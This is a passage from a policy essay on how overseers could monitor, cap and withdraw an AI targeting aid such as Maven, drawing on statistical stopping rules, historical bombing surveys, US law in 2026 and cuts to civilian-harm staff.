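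Three strikes a day is far fewer than in the war in Iran, where American forces averaged about 340 with Maven's help. The formula can also be used to calculate the number of wrong strikes from the daily rate. With the other numbers unchanged, a commander who insists on 340 a day is accepting about 2,050 wrong strikes before anyone discovers the fault. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, write that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Commanders who acted on all of them would reach a cap of 90 in less than six minutes.

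The overseer could leave a strike out of the cap if an analyst confirms the target beforehand from evidence that the aid neither supplied nor used, because the strike then depends much less on the aid's judgement. This would let a commander strike faster by having more targets confirmed this way.

### Deciding in advance when to restrict or withdraw the aid

Before any results arrive, the overseer should write down what each possible result will lead to. Officials who have praised an aid in public will be tempted to explain its failures away, while outcome bias can lead an overseer to judge it too harshly after one terrible strike.

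The rules below use the score from Wald's test, which rises after a wrong recommendation and falls after a right one. The thresholds of 19 and 1/19 come from the earlier example, and the rest are invented.

| What happens | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| The score reaches 5 | Halves the number of strikes that may await results |
| The score reaches 19 | Withdraws the aid |
| The score falls to 1/19 | Raises the cap and restarts the score at 1 |
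| A strike hits a school, hospital or other protected site | Pauses similar recommendations until assessors know the cause |
| More than half the results are still missing after twice the expected delay | Halves the cap, whatever the score |

A sound aid has at most a one in five chance of reaching a score of 5 before the overseer restarts the count, and about a one in 20 chance of reaching 19. More false alarms are acceptable at the lower threshold because the overseer can easily undo a restriction. Several failures with the same cause should also count as one, so that a single stale record can't end the use of a sound aid.

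The rule about protected sites would be new in the United States. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

Withdrawing the aid also has to be possible in practice. If analysts have stopped choosing targets without it, a commander may refuse to give it up during a war. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a comparison of bills before Congress, describes one from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton that would make the Pentagon study how AI affects its personnel's skills. An overseer could test whether analysts can still choose targets without the aid by having one team work without it for a day each month.

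### Choosing assessors with no stake in the answer

The people who assess the results should not run the aid or be responsible for the campaign. They also need access to the original images and logs, a budget that the campaign's commanders can't cut, and the right to choose which strikes to examine.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023 to help the armed forces avoid and investigate civilian deaths, is an example of a body without those powers. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), defence officials say the centre may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab school strike. One official said that colleagues had "boxed out" the centre when it tried to examine the 2025 strikes in Yemen.

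Even oversight can come to rely on self-reporting. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm. Offices entered their own progress in a tracking tool, and an official in the Pentagon's policy office told the reviewers that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff, which supports the most senior officers, replied that it had checked the entries from the regional commands. The reviewers couldn't access the tool to check either claim.

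The inspector general can investigate without the campaign's permission but can't make anyone act. When the inspector general recommended a plan to comply with the law on civilian harm, the policy office rejected the recommendation, and it remained unresolved. The rules for withdrawing a decision aid should therefore take effect automatically when the assessors report a certain score, unless a named official overrules them in writing.

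### Two surveys after the fighting

The United States has twice organised studies of what its bombing achieved, each with far more people than the team of about 30 that looked for wrecks in Kosovo.

| | US Strategic Bombing Survey | Gulf War Air Power Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | The Secretary of War, at President Roosevelt's direction, in November 1944 | The Secretary of the Air Force, in August 1991 |
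| Mandate | The effects of bombing Germany, later extended to Japan | All aspects of air warfare in the Gulf |
| Who led it | Franklin D'Olier, an insurance executive | Eliot Cohen, a university historian |
| Staff | Posts for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men | Civilian and military analysts, mostly under civilian team leaders |
| Access | Bombed cities and factories, captured records and thousands of interviews, but no Soviet-held areas | American records, databases and officers, but no bombed sites inside Iraq |
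| Main report | September 1945 for Europe, July 1946 for the Pacific | 1993 |

The bombing survey could check the results of the bombing so thoroughly because the Allies had occupied Germany. Its teams followed the armies in and, according to the survey's summary report, found war records in barns, in a hen house and twice in coffins. They concluded that German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944. The 1943 raids on ball-bearing factories, in which the Allies lost many bombers, had no measurable effect on essential war production, whereas later attacks on oil and transport were devastating. Wartime photographs correctly showed wrecked bearing factories, but not that German industry could move machines and draw on stocks.

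That answer came about two years after the raids, too late to change the campaign against Germany. It was still useful to those planning the war against Japan. Members of the survey met with the planners in June 1945 and recommended attacking railways, though the war ended before a railway campaign could have much effect.

Afterwards the Air Force and the Navy used the findings to argue over budgets, each quoting the passages that supported its own claims. Officers from the two services also wrote rival accounts of the Pacific war for the survey itself. In *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (2001), the historian Gian Gentile argues that Army airmen had shaped the survey's questions from the start. Historians still dispute the Pacific report's claim that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs or an invasion. An assessor with civilian leadership and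 wide access can still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

The Gulf War survey was formally less independent, because the Air Force commissioned it and employed its staff. It still rejected claims that about 80 Scud launchers had been destroyed, though the Air Force had good reason to welcome them. An outside committee of scholars, officials and retired officers from several services reviewed its work, and its teams were free to disagree with one another in print. The survey also left an archive and a database of strikes, which the GAO later used to check claims by the Pentagon and its contractors.

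That database may be the most important precedent for a decision aid. A survey published two years after a war comes too late to help anyone restrict the aid during that war, but its findings can be used to correct the training data for the next aid.

### Keeping records that late results can be scored against

Each recommendation needs an identification number that stays with it through approval, the strike and every later assessment. The record under that number should include the version of the aid, the data it used, the date of each observation, its estimates, the options it ranked lower and the reasons it gave. Officers should add what they changed and any warning they overruled.

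Suppose the overseer learns in September that a strike in March hit a farm. The record shows that version 4 of the aid recommended the strike, using a label that an image model produced in January. Version 4 went out of service in June, so the overseer can learn little from the failure about version 6's ranking. But if version 6 still uses the January labels, the overseer can find every current target that depends on them the same afternoon.

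The contract has to require the supplier to keep a working copy of each version, because without one nobody can rerun the recommendation with corrected figures. These copies matter more when the Pentagon changes suppliers, as it did when it replaced Claude.

Without such a record, it is hard to settle public disputes about AI's role in the war in Iran. In a sworn court statement quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief wrote that Grok, xAI's language model, had contributed to work in Maven that supported firing 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Woodcock and Dorsey make the much stronger claim that Grok "generated" those targets. A record for each target would show whether Grok suggested it, summarised a document about it or did something else.

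It is especially important to record overruled warnings in a dated log, which would show who knew about a problem and when. Just Security mentions reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst says colleagues repeatedly told senior staff that target records had gone years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. The analyst's claim is only one person's account.

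### What American rules required in late 2026

No American law explicitly limits where the armed forces may use AI in choosing and striking targets, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. Commanders are legally responsible for the decision and its consequences. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it covers autonomous weapons, not software that recommends targets to a person.

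The defence act for 2026 comes closest to requiring assessment of AI tools already in use. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. A framework for models could leave out strike results. Biden administration guidance on AI in national security also provided for evaluation by an "independent reviewing authority", but agencies could waive the safeguards, and Tech Policy Press calls the guidance's fate uncertain.

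Bills for the 2027 defence act go further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's version would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version has its own programme for reporting AI incidents and would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* calls this extension a "big change".

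None of this was law by mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers usually vote on a compromise in December or January.

Even if every provision survived, an overseer would lack two of the tools described above. Just Security finds that the Senate's AI bills don't provide for reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm, and that no proposal deals with the pace of AI-assisted operations. The testing is also in doubt, because the Senate text assigns it to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

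### Cuts to the civilian-protection staff

The law still requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In February 2025 senior officials proposed closing or drastically shrinking the centre. Fourteen months later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had not announced a decision, but the inspector general found that many offices had already stopped the work.

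The Intercept reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 to 9 during 2025, and that Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from 10 to 1. ProPublica puts the centre's earlier size at about 30, out of roughly 200 people assigned to this work across the armed forces. A letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026) puts the cut at the regional commands at more than 90%. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and the backlash may lead to a partial restoration, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

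The Army also stopped paying for a database, scheduled to open in October 2025, that would have given every command a standard way to report and record civilian harm. In May 2026, after American forces had used 13,629 munitions in Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation. He also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

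A low official count is hard to interpret when there are so few investigators. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars collected reports of at least 224 civilians killed in Yemen alone that spring. The Pentagon may have been unable to confirm some of these deaths, or may have missed them because it no longer had the staff to look.

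Software now does some of the work. The centre developed an AI assistant that cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. The Intercept gives no figure for the assistant's accuracy. The centre also used Maven to develop a tool that shows commanders where civilians are, and one defence official said it provided better protection. If that tool uses the same records as Maven, it could repeat the error that put a school on a target list.

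### The case against waiting

Caps and extra checks also harm people, because a launcher that aircraft leave alone tonight may fire at a city tomorrow. These victims are harder to count than the victims of a wrong strike. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to suit a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater.

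People choosing targets without AI also make terrible mistakes. Crootof recalls the American strike on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and one in Kabul in 2021 that killed 10 civilians, 7 of them children. In both cases the operators read ambiguous evidence as confirmation that the target was legitimate. If people working alone are wrong 25% of the time and the suspect aid is wrong only 20% of the time, a cap that returns 100 decisions to people causes five more wrong strikes. This is a serious objection to any cap that ignores how well people perform without the aid.

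The usual reply is that speed has value only if the targets are right. Officials from the Joint Staff and the regional commands told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their normal duties. Crootof cites research on special operations in which the rate of successful missions rose as the rate of civilian harm fell. However, better intelligence could have caused both changes, and a planned raid allows more time than a hunt for a moving launcher. Woodcock and Dorsey also object to comparing AI with error-prone humans, because people and software produce the result together. They regard the slower steps in targeting as time for people to doubt and verify.

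Which side is right probably depends on how quickly the target can leave. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a two-hour check catches 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | No check | Check, fixed sites | Check, mobile launchers (40% leave within two hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets struck | 80 | 80 | 48 |
| Wrong targets struck | 20 | 5 | 5 |

For fixed sites, the check has almost no downside. The school in Minab was a building that had stood apart from the military compound for about a decade, so a two-hour check would have lost nothing. For mobile launchers, the check prevents 15 wrong strikes but lets 32 real launchers escape. Whether the check is worthwhile there depends on how many people those launchers would kill and who was at the 15 wrong sites.

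The Pentagon could measure most of this. Archived drone and satellite images would show how many recommended vehicles moved within two hours, without anyone delaying a strike. Analysts who didn't know the results could recheck a random sample of past recommendations, which would show how many more errors they catch with two extra hours. Launch records could roughly show what escaped launchers did next.

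Comparing the aid with people requires verified outcomes for both. A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would require the Pentagon to show that an AI system's error rate is no higher than a trained operator's before waiving its ban on autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement. For a decision aid, a randomised trial like the one with loan officers would compare them more fairly. If military officers using the aid hit more real targets than those without it, and no more wrong ones, the overseer should raise the cap.
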